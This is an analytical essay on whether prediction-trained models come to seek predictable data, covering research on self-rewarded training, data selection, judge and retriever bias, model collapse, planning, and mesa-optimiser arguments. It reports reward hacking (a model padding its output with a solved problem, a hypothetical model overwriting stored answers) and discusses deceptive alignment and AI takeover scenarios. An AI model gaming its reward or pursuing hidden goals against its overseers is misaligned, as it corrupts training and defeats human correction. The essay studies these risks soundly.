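| A learnable puzzle | 3 bits | 1 bit | Learning progress, until practice stops helping |

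Berseth and colleagues note that learning-progress methods avoid the problem noise causes for novelty-seeking agents. Van de Cruys and colleagues offer a similar account of people, in which we enjoy reducing prediction error faster than we expected and so prefer rich surroundings to dark rooms.

The benefit depends on how the program measures progress. If it subtracts this minute's loss from last minute's, an agent that walks from the street into a familiar dark room can register 3 bits of progress without having learned anything. To avoid rewarding this, the program has to test the old and new versions of the model on the same observations. Then the agent is rewarded only for learning. It still has a reason to influence its data, but the reward favors data it can learn from, which is also the usual aim when models pick their own training examples.

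### Language models that score their own text

A language model can become an agent of this kind once it trains on text it has written, since its output is then part of its input. If developers also reward it for assigning that text a high probability, it can earn the reward by writing something dull, such as one word repeated a hundred times.

In 2025 several groups tried rewards of roughly this kind as a way to improve reasoning without an answer key. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own confidence. At each word, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

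self-certainty = average of D(even spread ‖ model's probabilities)

With a vocabulary of two words, a 50/50 guess scores 0 and a 90/10 guess scores 0.74 bits. Zhao and colleagues trained models on maths problems and found that Intuitor did about as well on maths tests as the same algorithm rewarded for correct answers. Intuitor also carried over better to programming.

The experiments also revealed a failure. When an unchanging copy of the original model did the scoring, the model in training learned to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its average confidence. The model was steering through text, adding a passage to its own output because the passage was easy. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this particular trick in these experiments.

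Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded agreement instead. The model answered each question many times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did when rewards were based on the real answers. After longer training, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give the same answer to every question, which made all its attempts agree and earn the reward.

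A simple example explains both the gains and the collapse. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of attempts and spreads the rest over several wrong answers. The majority answer will nearly always be right, so rewarding agreement moves the model towards 100% accuracy. On another question, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30%, so the same reward moves it towards being wrong every time. Accuracy improves overall if questions of the first kind outnumber the second. The model needs no new information for this, only more consistent use of what it knows. But once it gives the same answer on every attempt at each question, the reward no longer favours correct answers, because an answer that ignores the question earns as much as one that solves it.

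### Predictable text without a reward for it

Models may come to write more predictable text even when developers reward something else. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li et al., 2024) compared pretrained language models with versions tuned on human feedback. The tuned models were worse at predicting ordinary text, but their own writing was more predictable to them. Their different answers to the same prompt also tended to share certain phrases, called anchor spans. Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases help a model keep a long answer coherent.

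One could take this as a sign that the tuned models prefer easy inputs, but there is a simpler reading. If a model writes by sampling from its own probabilities, the average surprise of its text to itself is

Σ p(text) × (−log₂ p(text)) = H(model)

which is the entropy of those probabilities. Anything that concentrates a model on fewer answers will therefore make its writing more predictable to it. Human feedback does this whenever people consistently prefer some kinds of answer, and a model rewarded for politeness would become more predictable too. The result shows that predictability can be a by-product of tuning. To show that a model pursues it, one would have to offer a choice between two equally well-rewarded answers, one of which leads to easier text later, and see whether the model favours that one more than its training on human preferences would explain.

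### Reinforcement learning on stored text

Reinforcement learning alone does not make a predictor steer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to reason in writing before it guesses the next word of a stored text, then rewards it if the guess matches the word already in the file. The learning algorithm belongs to the same family as those in the confidence experiments, and the model generates plenty of its own text.

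If the passage is "she put the kettle on to make some" and the stored next word is "tea", the model can write a paragraph about kettles before it guesses, and that paragraph becomes part of its input. Nothing it writes can replace "tea" with an easier word or change which passage comes next. The reward depends only on whether the paragraph led to the right guess, not on whether the paragraph was predictable. So the model has the same reason as an ordinary predictor to understand the text, and no more reason to make it easier to predict. If developers instead rewarded the model's confidence in its own paragraph, they would bring back the incentive to write predictable text, even with the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

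Reinforcement learning removes one protection because, like other trial-and-error methods, it can favour a model that corrupts its own recorded score. In the basic setup the model only writes text, so it has little opportunity to do this. But if developers gave it tools that could edit files, and it happened to overwrite the stored word with its own guess, the program would record a match and training would make the overwriting more common.

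## What happens when a model helps choose its own training data?

A model can influence which data it is trained on. In Byrnes's solar-cell example, this happens by accident when the model's answer determines which articles it trains on next. Researchers have also deliberately let models help choose their training data for years. Some selection rules pull training towards easy data by keeping the examples the model already predicts well, while others discard those examples.

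### Starting with the easy examples

*Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) chooses training data by low loss. The paper deals with models that infer something unlabelled, such as where the car is in a photo labelled only "car". Training such a model on everything at once often leads to a poor solution that no small change improves. Starting with easy examples can help, but what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm, so *self-paced learning* ranks examples by the model's own loss.

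The program lowers a single score by adjusting both the weights and the list of examples:

score = Σ vᵢ × lossᵢ − b × Σ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the program keeps example i and 0 if it leaves it out, and b is a bonus for each example kept. (Kumar and colleagues write the bonus as 1/K and add a term that depends only on the weights.) Suppose three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5:

| Examples kept | Score with no bonus | Score with a bonus of 1 each |
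|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| The first two | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| All three | 3.6 | 0.6 |

With no bonus, the best choice is to use no data, because even the file of zeros scores worse than an empty file. With a bonus of 1, the program keeps the first two examples. In general, with a bonus of b, it keeps any example whose loss is below b.

The preference for easy data is temporary. In the experiments, the program raised the bonus by 30% each round, so if the losses above stayed the same, the third example would enter after four rounds, when the bonus reached 2.86. Training stops only once every example is in use, so the last round is ordinary training on the full set. In 40 experiments on working out which nouns in a document refer to the same thing, Kumar and colleagues found that the method reached a significantly better solution 11 times and a significantly worse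 one once. They also classified DNA sequences for five proteins. The error on test data fell from 35.4% to 30.8% for one protein, where ordinary training had got stuck, and changed by 0.6 points or less for the other four.

If developers never raised the bonus, the model could neglect hard examples for good. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (2018) proves that self-paced learning amounts to lowering a different, hidden loss, which rises more slowly as the ordinary loss grows. For the rule above this is easy to see. A kept example adds its loss minus b to the score and an omitted one adds 0, so each example adds

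min(loss, b) − b

When b is 1, the third example counts the same whether its loss is 2.5 or 25. It produces no gradient, and the model can get much worse at it without penalty.

Even so, moving an example on or off the list does not in itself improve the score. An example enters or leaves when its loss equals b, and at that point it adds 0 either way. Changing the weights can therefore improve the score only by making the model predict stored examples better. The preference for easy data comes from the rule the developers wrote to set each vᵢ.

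### Asking for the hard ones

In *active learning*, the program picks examples for people to label, usually because labels are expensive. Kumar and colleagues contrast their own method with active learning, which usually chooses the example closest to the boundary between two categories or the one whose prediction is least certain. The program can't rank examples by loss, because they have no labels yet, but it can use the expected loss under the model's own predicted probabilities, which is the entropy of those probabilities.

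A spam filter might give three messages probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 of being spam. The entropies are 0.08, 0.47 and 1 bit, so the program selects the third message for labeling. The filter then trains on messages that are harder than average, which is the opposite of what the all-zeros worry would lead us to expect.

The data now depend on the weights, because a filter with different weights would have been unsure about different messages. A filter that was falsely certain about all the confusing messages would receive fewer of them in its training data. But ordinary updates don't reward this false certainty, because they leave out the influence term.

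If people label some messages more or less at random, the program can get stuck requesting labels for them, much as a curious agent gets stuck watching a screen of static.

### Problems that a model sets itself

A model can also write its own exercises. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes short Python programs and inputs for them. As the solver, it must work out whichever piece is missing, which can be the output, an input that would give a certain output, or the program itself. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

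The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

- 0, if it always succeeds or never succeeds
- 1 − success rate, otherwise

A program that prints a million zeros earns the proposer nothing, because the solver would always get it right. Among tasks with mixed results, the formula pays most for those solved least often, but a very hard task will usually fail on every attempt and earn nothing either. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

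(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this works out as follows:

| True success rate | Average reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 |

The proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, those tasks become too easy and the proposer has to find harder ones.

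The overall objective in the paper adds the two roles' rewards together, and an agent that maximised this sum could prefer trivial tasks. With equal weights, a task with a 25% success rate earns 0.65 for the proposal and 0.25 for the answer, or 0.90 in total, while a trivial task earns 0 and 1, or 1 in total. Training doesn't push the model towards trivial tasks because it rewards each output only for its own role, so a proposal gets no credit for making the answer easy. If developers merged the two rewards, the model would again have a reason to propose trivial tasks.

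The proposer's reward measures how difficult a task is for the solver, although it is meant to measure how much the solver would learn. For example, a program might scramble a number by long arithmetic and return one of four values. If the solver can only guess, it succeeds a quarter of the time, so the proposer gets nearly the maximum reward even though the solver learns nothing. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. This check removes most programs that draw random numbers, but it wouldn't remove this one, because its output doesn't change between runs.

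The method raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on human-written programming and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Little of the gain seems to come from rewarding the choice of tasks, though. A general-purpose model of the same size rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and still reached 45.4 when only the solver was trained and the proposer just followed its prompt.

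That prompt included some of the model's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Replacing it with a fixed prompt lowered performance by 3 points, about twice as much as removing the proposer's training did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier tasks helped by making the new ones more varied.

### Do language-model judges favour text they can predict?

Developers also use language models as judges, for instance to decide which of two answers is better, and the verdicts can become training data. Such a judge may favour predictable text even though nobody asks it to.

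Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they had preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they had preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the highest bias score of the eight models. Three models had negative scores, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

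A judge can get a high bias score on this measure by making an informed guess, without favouring its own writing. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the pairs with a clear winner. A judge that couldn't tell good answers from bad, but always chose the model with the better record, would agree with people every time GPT-4 won and never when it lost. Its bias score would be 1, the highest possible.

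To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues used *perplexity*, a standard measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = 2^(average loss per word, in bits)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and an average loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and checked how often each model, acting as a judge, picked the first answer. Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that a judge favours its own answers because they are familiar to it. But they couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

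Later work has lowered estimates of the bias. A judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, not because it favours its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning on average, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance.

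Some bias remained, mainly in larger models. On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights showed no extra preference for their own inferior answers. The extra preference was 4.9 points at 7 billion weights, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. If that trend holds for much larger models, the remaining bias would be greatest in the judges developers most want to use.

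Predictability explains only part of what remains. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers in different languages, found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity between the answers. It also found that, at the same difference in perplexity, the judge picked an English answer more often when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

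Another test compared texts that were similarly predictable to a judge. If familiarity alone caused self-preference, judges should treat their own outputs and other models' outputs alike in this comparison. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among the most predictable quarter of outputs, judges still favoured their own. The ratio was 1.48 on a coding test, where 1 means no preference, but only 1.03 on a health test. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, and researchers still disagree about the cause of the rest.

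### Search systems and machine-written text

A similar dispute concerns retrievers, the programs that find documents relevant to a query. Developers build many of them by training a language model further on queries paired with relevant documents. Several studies found that such retrievers rank a machine-rewritten document above the human original, even though the two have the same meaning.

*Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that predictability raises the relevance scores retrievers give to documents. The team had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls the randomness of word choice. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores. For one retriever, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three collections tested.

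Wang and colleagues then used a two-stage regression to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a machine wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Of 18 estimates across six retrievers and three collections, 16 had the expected sign and 10 were statistically significant. They call the effect "relatively weak", but point out that even a small advantage can rank one document above another.

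Unfortunately, the regression can't rule out other causes. Since the first stage uses only the author's identity, the estimate reduces to a single division:

effect = difference in average score ÷ difference in average perplexity

If the retriever scores machine versions 0.6 higher and their perplexity is 3 points lower, the estimated effect of perplexity is −0.2 per point. The estimate would be the same if the retriever were responding to tidy phrasing and ignoring perplexity. The paper's correction for perplexity had uneven results, which fits this doubt. On one collection of scientific papers, it turned a retriever's slight preference for machine text (2.9% on the paper's scale) into a 29% preference for human text.

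Two papers from 2026 trace the bias to the training examples. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of queries and relevant passages. They measured the gap between the scores for human and machine versions as a percentage of the average score. Before this training, the retriever Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on one collection and 17.7% on another. Afterwards, it favoured machine text by 25.5% and 22.6%.

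Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder, the part that turns text into numbers. If the retriever favoured predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually have the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as would happen by chance, and in only 42.2% of cases for the original Contriever on one collection.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 retrievers on 14 collections and suggests how training examples produce this preference. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable, on average, than the rest of the collection. A retriever can therefore lower its training loss by using fluency as a shortcut, which later favours machine-written text. But perplexity is only a small part of the shortcut. Over about 57.6 million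 query-document pairs, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.021 and −0.033, which accounts for roughly a thousandth of the variation at most.

On this account, the retriever gains nothing from predictable data. Its training rewarded it for matching people's labels, and those labels happened to correlate with fluent writing. The same kind of training can produce the opposite preference if the examples are different. When Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on human-written passages from one of their collections, all four came to favour human text.

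### When the bias reaches a training set

A biased judge or retriever can change what later models learn if developers use it to collect or filter training data. Perplexity filtering favors predictable text by design. A program scores each web page with an existing model and discards those that the model predicts badly, since many of them are garbled. But some useless pages, such as repeated menus and legal notices, also have low perplexity, and a long file of zeros would have about the lowest of all. A filter that kept only the most predictable pages would therefore select the kind of data described in the all-zeros worry, even if no model sought easy data. Developers can avoid this by discarding pages with very low perplexity as well as those with very high perplexity.

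How much the bias grows depends on where the next batch of data comes from. Suppose half of a collection is in a plain style and half in an unusual one, and a filter keeps 60% of the plain documents and 40% of the others. The plain share rises to 60%. If developers apply the same filter to a fresh human collection for the next model, the share is 60% again. If each new collection instead consists of text from the latest model, and each model reproduces the styles in proportion, the share rises to 69%, then 77%, and reaches 88% after five rounds of filtering.

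Xion and Nejdl's experiments give some evidence for such a loop. They trained retrievers on passages that Llama 2 had rewritten, and in seven of eight cases the trained retriever favoured machine text in the top position. Contriever favoured human text by 96.4% when trained on one collection's original passages, but machine text by 49.7% when trained on the rewritten ones. The researchers warn that, as machine text spreads on the web, retrievers trained on it may push human writing further down the rankings. They didn't test the loop itself, which would mean using each retriever's choices to train the next. Their results also suggest that the loop could run in the other direction, since retrievers trained on human text often favoured human text.

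How developers compare filters determines whether anything rewards the narrowing. Suppose they train one model on each filtered set and keep the filter whose model has the lowest loss on its own set. The filter that leaves the most predictable text then has an advantage, so this outer loop would select for easy data. Developers could avoid this by testing every model on the same stored texts.

### Losing variety by chance

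Repeated training on a model's own output can narrow the data even without a filter, an effect known as *model collapse*. Wang and colleagues mention two reasons machine-written text lacks rare material: text generators often favour the most probable words, and models learn rare patterns imperfectly.

Favouring probable words has an effect that compounds quickly when models train on generated text. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so two phrasings with shares of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. If a new model trains only on that text and generates at the same temperature, the more common phrasing rises to 84%, and another round takes it to 96%. The lowest achievable loss on the choice falls from 0.97 bits to 0.23. Developers may have chosen this temperature only to avoid garbled sentences.

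Variety can disappear even if the program samples from the model's exact probabilities. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents that the current model wrote. The phrase is missing from all of them with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a phrase is missing from the training data, a model that copies the frequencies in that data will never produce it, and neither will any model trained only on that model's output. The phrase's average share across runs doesn't change, because in other runs it becomes more common by chance. But once its share reaches zero in a run, it stays there, so phrases keep disappearing and the text becomes easier to predict. Phrases that made the surrounding text easy to guess can be lost too, since this depends on how rare they are and on chance. Larger samples slow the process, and fresh human writing can bring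 lost phrases back.

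## Could a predictor trained on fixed data steer anyway?

A model can steer even if its training never rewarded steering, because training also produces side effects. Training on prediction rewards looking ahead, and a model that looks ahead badly might choose an output because of what that output would lead to. Such training also rewards general problem-solving, which might come with a goal that extends beyond the next prediction.

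In his 2019 follow-up post, Byrnes described the problem with looking ahead. He was worried about predictors in an *interactive environment*, where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs. A model trained only on fixed data enters such an environment as soon as people start using it.

### Judging whole stories

A good predictor often has to look past the next word. For example, whether "I bought" is followed by "a" or "an" depends on the word after the article. A viewer who recognises the start of a commercial break has implicitly predicted the next few minutes of television as well as the next frame. Byrnes therefore expected capable predictors to consider several ways a file might continue, choose the most coherent one, and fill in the missing part to match.

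This could go wrong with his solar-cell question if the system's predictions take into account that its answer determines what it reads next. "Hematite" followed by clear papers makes a more coherent story than "pyrite" followed by confusing ones. The system would therefore answer "hematite", even though the clarity of the papers has no bearing on which material is more promising.

A commenter called interstice replied that this reasoning is inconsistent. A system that expects the answer "pyrite" must also expect some article about pyrite to follow. However surprising each possible article is, their probabilities have to add up to the probability of "pyrite". Some invented numbers show what difference this makes:

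| | Pyrite | Hematite |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Equally likely continuations | 100 | 10 |
| Probability of each whole text | 0.006 | 0.04 |

A program that samples from these probabilities answers "pyrite" 60% of the time, however hard the articles are to predict. A program that searches for the single likeliest text always answers "hematite", because each hematite text is nearly seven times as likely as any pyrite text. The first word of a hematite text has 0.58 bits more surprisal, but the rest has 3.32 bits less. The search therefore makes the same choice as a system that wants easy data, although the program has no wants.

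The same search would also choose the plea from a system "trapped in a GPU". With the figures used earlier, the plea adds 300 bits and has one chance in a thousand of working, so the text "plea, then a million zeros" has a probability of about 2^−310. An honest guess followed by any particular file of a million random bits has a probability of at most 2^−1,000,000. Together, the honest continuations are far more likely than the plea, but the search compares continuations one at a time.

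Interstice proposed sampling as a remedy, which ordinary language models can already do. Byrnes accepted the logic but worried that a practical system might use rules of thumb to compare a few specific stories instead of adding up all the possibilities.

Training on fixed data works against that shortcut. If the system compared only the best text of each kind, it would give "pyrite" a probability of 0.006/0.046, or 13%. Where the stored texts say "pyrite" 60% of the time, its average loss on that word would be 1.84 bits, compared with 0.97 for the correct probability. Gradient descent would push the probability back towards 60%. But training corrects the probability only in situations like those in the data. A model could handle ordinary sentences correctly and still take the shortcut when it detects that its answer will determine its next input.

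### When a search program picks the text

People sometimes add the faulty search themselves by generating text with *beam search*, which keeps the few most likely partial texts at each step and extends them all. In the pyrite example, a beam search that keeps two texts would start with one about pyrite and one about hematite. If each continuation counts as one step, the two most likely texts after that step would both be about hematite.

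Searches of this kind tend to find dull text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) discusses the gap between the probability a model assigns to a text and the text's quality, and proposes a beam search that rules out degenerate outputs, such as empty or repetitive ones. An empty answer can be likelier than a full one because the probabilities of the words multiply. If each word of a 20-word answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, so an empty answer with a probability of one in 10,000 is about a hundred times likelier.

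An empty answer is much like a file of zeros, but in this case the preference for it comes from a separate program that developers can replace. The model's own probabilities may be perfectly accurate.

### Getting cause and effect backwards

Byrnes thought that a system could still choose "hematite" for the wrong reason if it reasoned wrongly about causes. Suppose it gives "pyrite" a probability of 60% and, from its general experience of journals, gives baffling articles a probability of 10%. It then infers that answering "pyrite" always leads to baffling articles, which means the articles must be at least as likely as "pyrite". The system should resolve the conflict by raising its estimate for the articles, since the answer causes them. If it instead lowers "pyrite" to 10%, it is choosing its answer based on what the answer would cause.

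People make this mistake too, for instance when they reject a forecast only because its consequences sound bizarre. Byrnes expected a system to make the right correction more often than chance, but saw no way to guarantee it. A system might also find something improbable without knowing why, and then it couldn't tell which estimate to change.

Demski, commenting on the post, thought that interstice's appeal to logic didn't settle the matter, because a predictor that reasons step by step will keep finding conflicts among its own probabilities, and it is hard to say how it should resolve them. But he saw no reason for a model to search through possible futures if it learns only the probability of the next word given the previous ones, because searching would give it no new information. He could imagine such a search in a system that looks for explanations of what it has read. It might also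 help a system trained to fill gaps anywhere in a text, which could check a guess against the words that would follow. He still wasn't convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour.

Even if a system makes this mistake, it won't necessarily seek out easy data. Byrnes mainly expected it to favour inputs it considers typical, and long runs of zeros, though easy to predict, are rare in most datasets. He had to assume they were common to make his story about the plea work. He thought a drift towards unambiguous inputs was possible but less likely, and that it would come from the system picking the single most likely story.

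By 2021, Byrnes regarded the mistake as one of many ordinary reasoning errors. He expected it to appear early in training and fade as the system learned to monitor its own thinking. He was also considering a predictor as one component of a larger AI, so he no longer needed the firm guarantee he had wanted in 2019.

His optimism seems reasonable where the error lowers accuracy that training can measure. It is less convincing for a model trained on fixed data and then frozen, because that model never learns from a case in which its own answer determined the next article.

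### Computation that serves later words

Training on fixed text can reward a language model for preparing for later tokens (words or parts of words). In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much models do this. They call it *pre-caching* when a model computes something of no use for the current token because it will help with later ones. Their alternative explanation is *breadcrumbs*, in which whatever helps with the current token happens to help later too.

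To separate the two, they compared ordinary training with *myopic* training, which blocks the gradients from later words, as in the experiments described earlier.

They first built a task that is hard to do without preparation. The model reads a list of random numbers. At most steps it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to compute a rapidly varying function of each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. When this happened at one step in ten, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.016 and the myopic one 0.97. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model had learned to calculate the function for each number as it arrived, before it knew whether it would need the result.

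Natural text required much less preparation. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use its computations from earlier words had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs provided about 94% of the benefit of those computations. Wu and colleagues also estimated that preparing for later words raised the ordinary model's loss on the current word by only 0.02. Pre-caching was more important in the larger models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion weights.

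The amount of preparation also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded information about the next few tokens. On a task where working backwards from the end helps, they encoded much more about distant tokens.

### Do models choose words to reach a rhyme?

Pre-caching changes a model's internal state, but steering would also require the model to choose words for what they make possible later. Researchers can look for this in rhyming couplets, because a poet often picks the middle of a line to suit its last word. *What's the plan?* (2026) defines *forward planning* as representing a later word in advance, in a way that influences the word the model eventually writes. In *backward planning*, the model also uses that representation to choose words in between that make the later word more likely. The paper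 reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

Other experiments suggest that planning is less common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the internal features that represent a rhyme sound in Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, this changed the final rhyme and some of the words leading up to it. The researchers then gave the changed words to unaltered models, which still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had apparently done little to prepare for the new rhyme. The figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly. The researchers concluded that the models plan forward but not backward.

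A model's internal states can also contain information about a later word without that information having any effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from internal states at the end of the first line in all three model families they tested. But swapping those states showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them for its rhyme. The other models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

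Even clear backward planning in a poem wouldn't show that a model prefers predictable text. Poets choose words to reach their rhymes, so a model has to anticipate the rhyme to predict how a poet's line will continue. A model that only reproduced poets' habits would also plan backward. It would be steering only if its choices led to predictable endings more often than poets' choices do in its training data.

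### Goals inside a predictor

A model might also steer because it has acquired a goal. A *learned optimiser*, also called a mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that searches among options using some internal criterion. Byrnes thinks training may well turn predictors into learned optimisers, since a model could predict better by trying several ways to analyse a passage and using the most promising. If its criterion is a poor guide to accuracy, it will make bad predictions, which he regards as a lack of ability rather than a danger.

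Byrnes thinks the danger depends on whether expected effects on the outside world influence what the model computes. Every processing step has effects inside the program, which would be the same if the computer ran in a sealed bunker. It also has effects outside, such as heat, radio signals and words on a screen. Byrnes calls a step *fourth-wall-breaking*, after the imaginary wall between actors and audience, if its expected outside effects are part of why it happens. Otherwise, he calls it *within-universe*.

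His distinction depends on why the model makes a forecast, however large the forecast's effect. A forecast of a bank run might cause a panic even if the model computed it only to match the evidence. The model would be breaking the fourth wall if it chose the same forecast because a panic would be easy to predict.

Byrnes suspected that training on fixed data would not produce fourth-wall-breaking processing, because a model gains nothing by starting to do a little of it. He called this a hunch and offered a possible counterexample. Some people believe they live in a computer simulation, and a few of them may try to influence whoever runs it, although they have never seen any effect of doing so. However, people already choose actions for their consequences, so he thought this behavior might be harder for a predictor to develop.

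### Would a model that plans be simpler?

Evan Hubinger, who had led a 2019 paper on learned optimisers, objected that a model can end up with a goal even if training doesn't reward it. Many models can fit the same data, and gradient descent may tend to find the simpler ones. If the simplest accurate predictor contains a planner with its own aims in the real world, training could produce that predictor. Hubinger was especially worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later.

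Byrnes replied that simplicity favours such a model only if the task needs real-world planning. A robot trained to manufacture goods, for example, has to negotiate with suppliers, find substitute materials and repair itself, so it needs a real-world planner in any case. The simplest successful robot might combine that planner with a very simple goal, such as making its camera image white, and do its job to stay in operation. A predictor only has to guess hidden parts of stored data. If it can do this without real-world planning, it is simpler without a planner.

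Byrnes and Hubinger disagreed about whether a predictor can do without real-world planning. Byrnes described a possible objection, which Hubinger confirmed was his own, that predicting well already requires modelling the world and searching among strategies, and that a system with those abilities may need little more to plan in the real world. Byrnes thought this was probably wrong, but wasn't certain.

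A model that predicts chess games between experts may need to search through possible moves, since experts do. To use that search for steering, it would also need a list of its own possible outputs, a model of how readers respond to them and a reason to prefer some responses. The model can learn how readers respond from text about persuasion. Predicting stored text doesn't obviously require the model to connect these parts and apply them to its own outputs, but nobody knows how much extra complexity connecting them would require in a large neural network.

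### Deciding what to think about

An older argument is that a capable predictor can't avoid having goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes it in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), in response to the idea of an oracle that just answers questions. He argues that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose which information to gather, which methods to use and how to improve its own code. He allows that one could avoid the word "goal", but maintains that a powerful pressure towards good answers must be present somewhere.

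Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate this as an argument about systems trained to imitate people, and call it the attention-director argument:

1. To imitate people, a system predicts what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
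4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and do so.

Their version fits a trained predictor better than Yudkowsky's original does, because a predictor trained on fixed data doesn't gather its own information or rewrite its code. Gradient descent corrects the predictor's guesses about stored data, which can provide the pressure towards good answers that he says is necessary.

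Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention-directing part, which they call the subagent, would probably not learn that it can affect the world. To choose its actions, it needs a model of their consequences. In *Model N*, its actions affect only the computation that leads to the current prediction, and nothing matters after that computation ends. In *Model M*, its actions also change the state of a computer on Earth, which has further effects. Computers are built to isolate their calculations, so the subagent will never have observed an outside effect while it was working. Both models fit its experience, but Model N is simpler, so the subagent should rely on it.

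Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M always needs extra complexity, because it must include a rule for inserting each possible action into the right computer. A system that predicts people must already model Earth, including the computer it runs on, but that model of Earth covers only the actions the subagent really takes. To compare options, the subagent also needs predictions of what would happen if it acted differently, and those require the rule.

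The weakest premise is that this addition is large. Suppose the subagent already knows about a billion computers and only has to identify the one it runs on. Picking one item out of a billion takes about 30 bits, which would make Model M roughly a billion times less plausible than Model N. Training on stored text provides little evidence to offset this, but ordinary use could provide plenty. Suppose the model writes a 20-word sentence, with 3 bits of surprise per word, and the same sentence then appears in its next input with a user's reply. If the subagent assumed that its outputs had no effect on its inputs, this would be a 60-bit coincidence. Model M would predict the repetition, which would make it far more plausible than Model N.

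A capable model might not need to see this happen. In the discussion of his 2019 post, Byrnes argued that an advanced system with general knowledge and some information about its own processing could work out that it was an AI and then infer how people use AIs.

Cohen and Hutter's argument still helps if the subagent cares only about the current prediction. Suppose that prediction has an expected loss of 3 bits. Even if the subagent were sure of Model M, steering could save at most those 3 bits, and only if it worked before the prediction was finished, which leaves too little time to take over the world. If the subagent instead cared about a million bits of later data, a one-in-a-million chance of making them all predictable would save about 1 bit on average. Cohen and Hutter note that prediction is a short-term goal, but they give this less weight than the contrast between the two models.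 The short-term goal may be the stronger part of their case, since training on fixed data gives a subagent no evident reason to care about later predictions.

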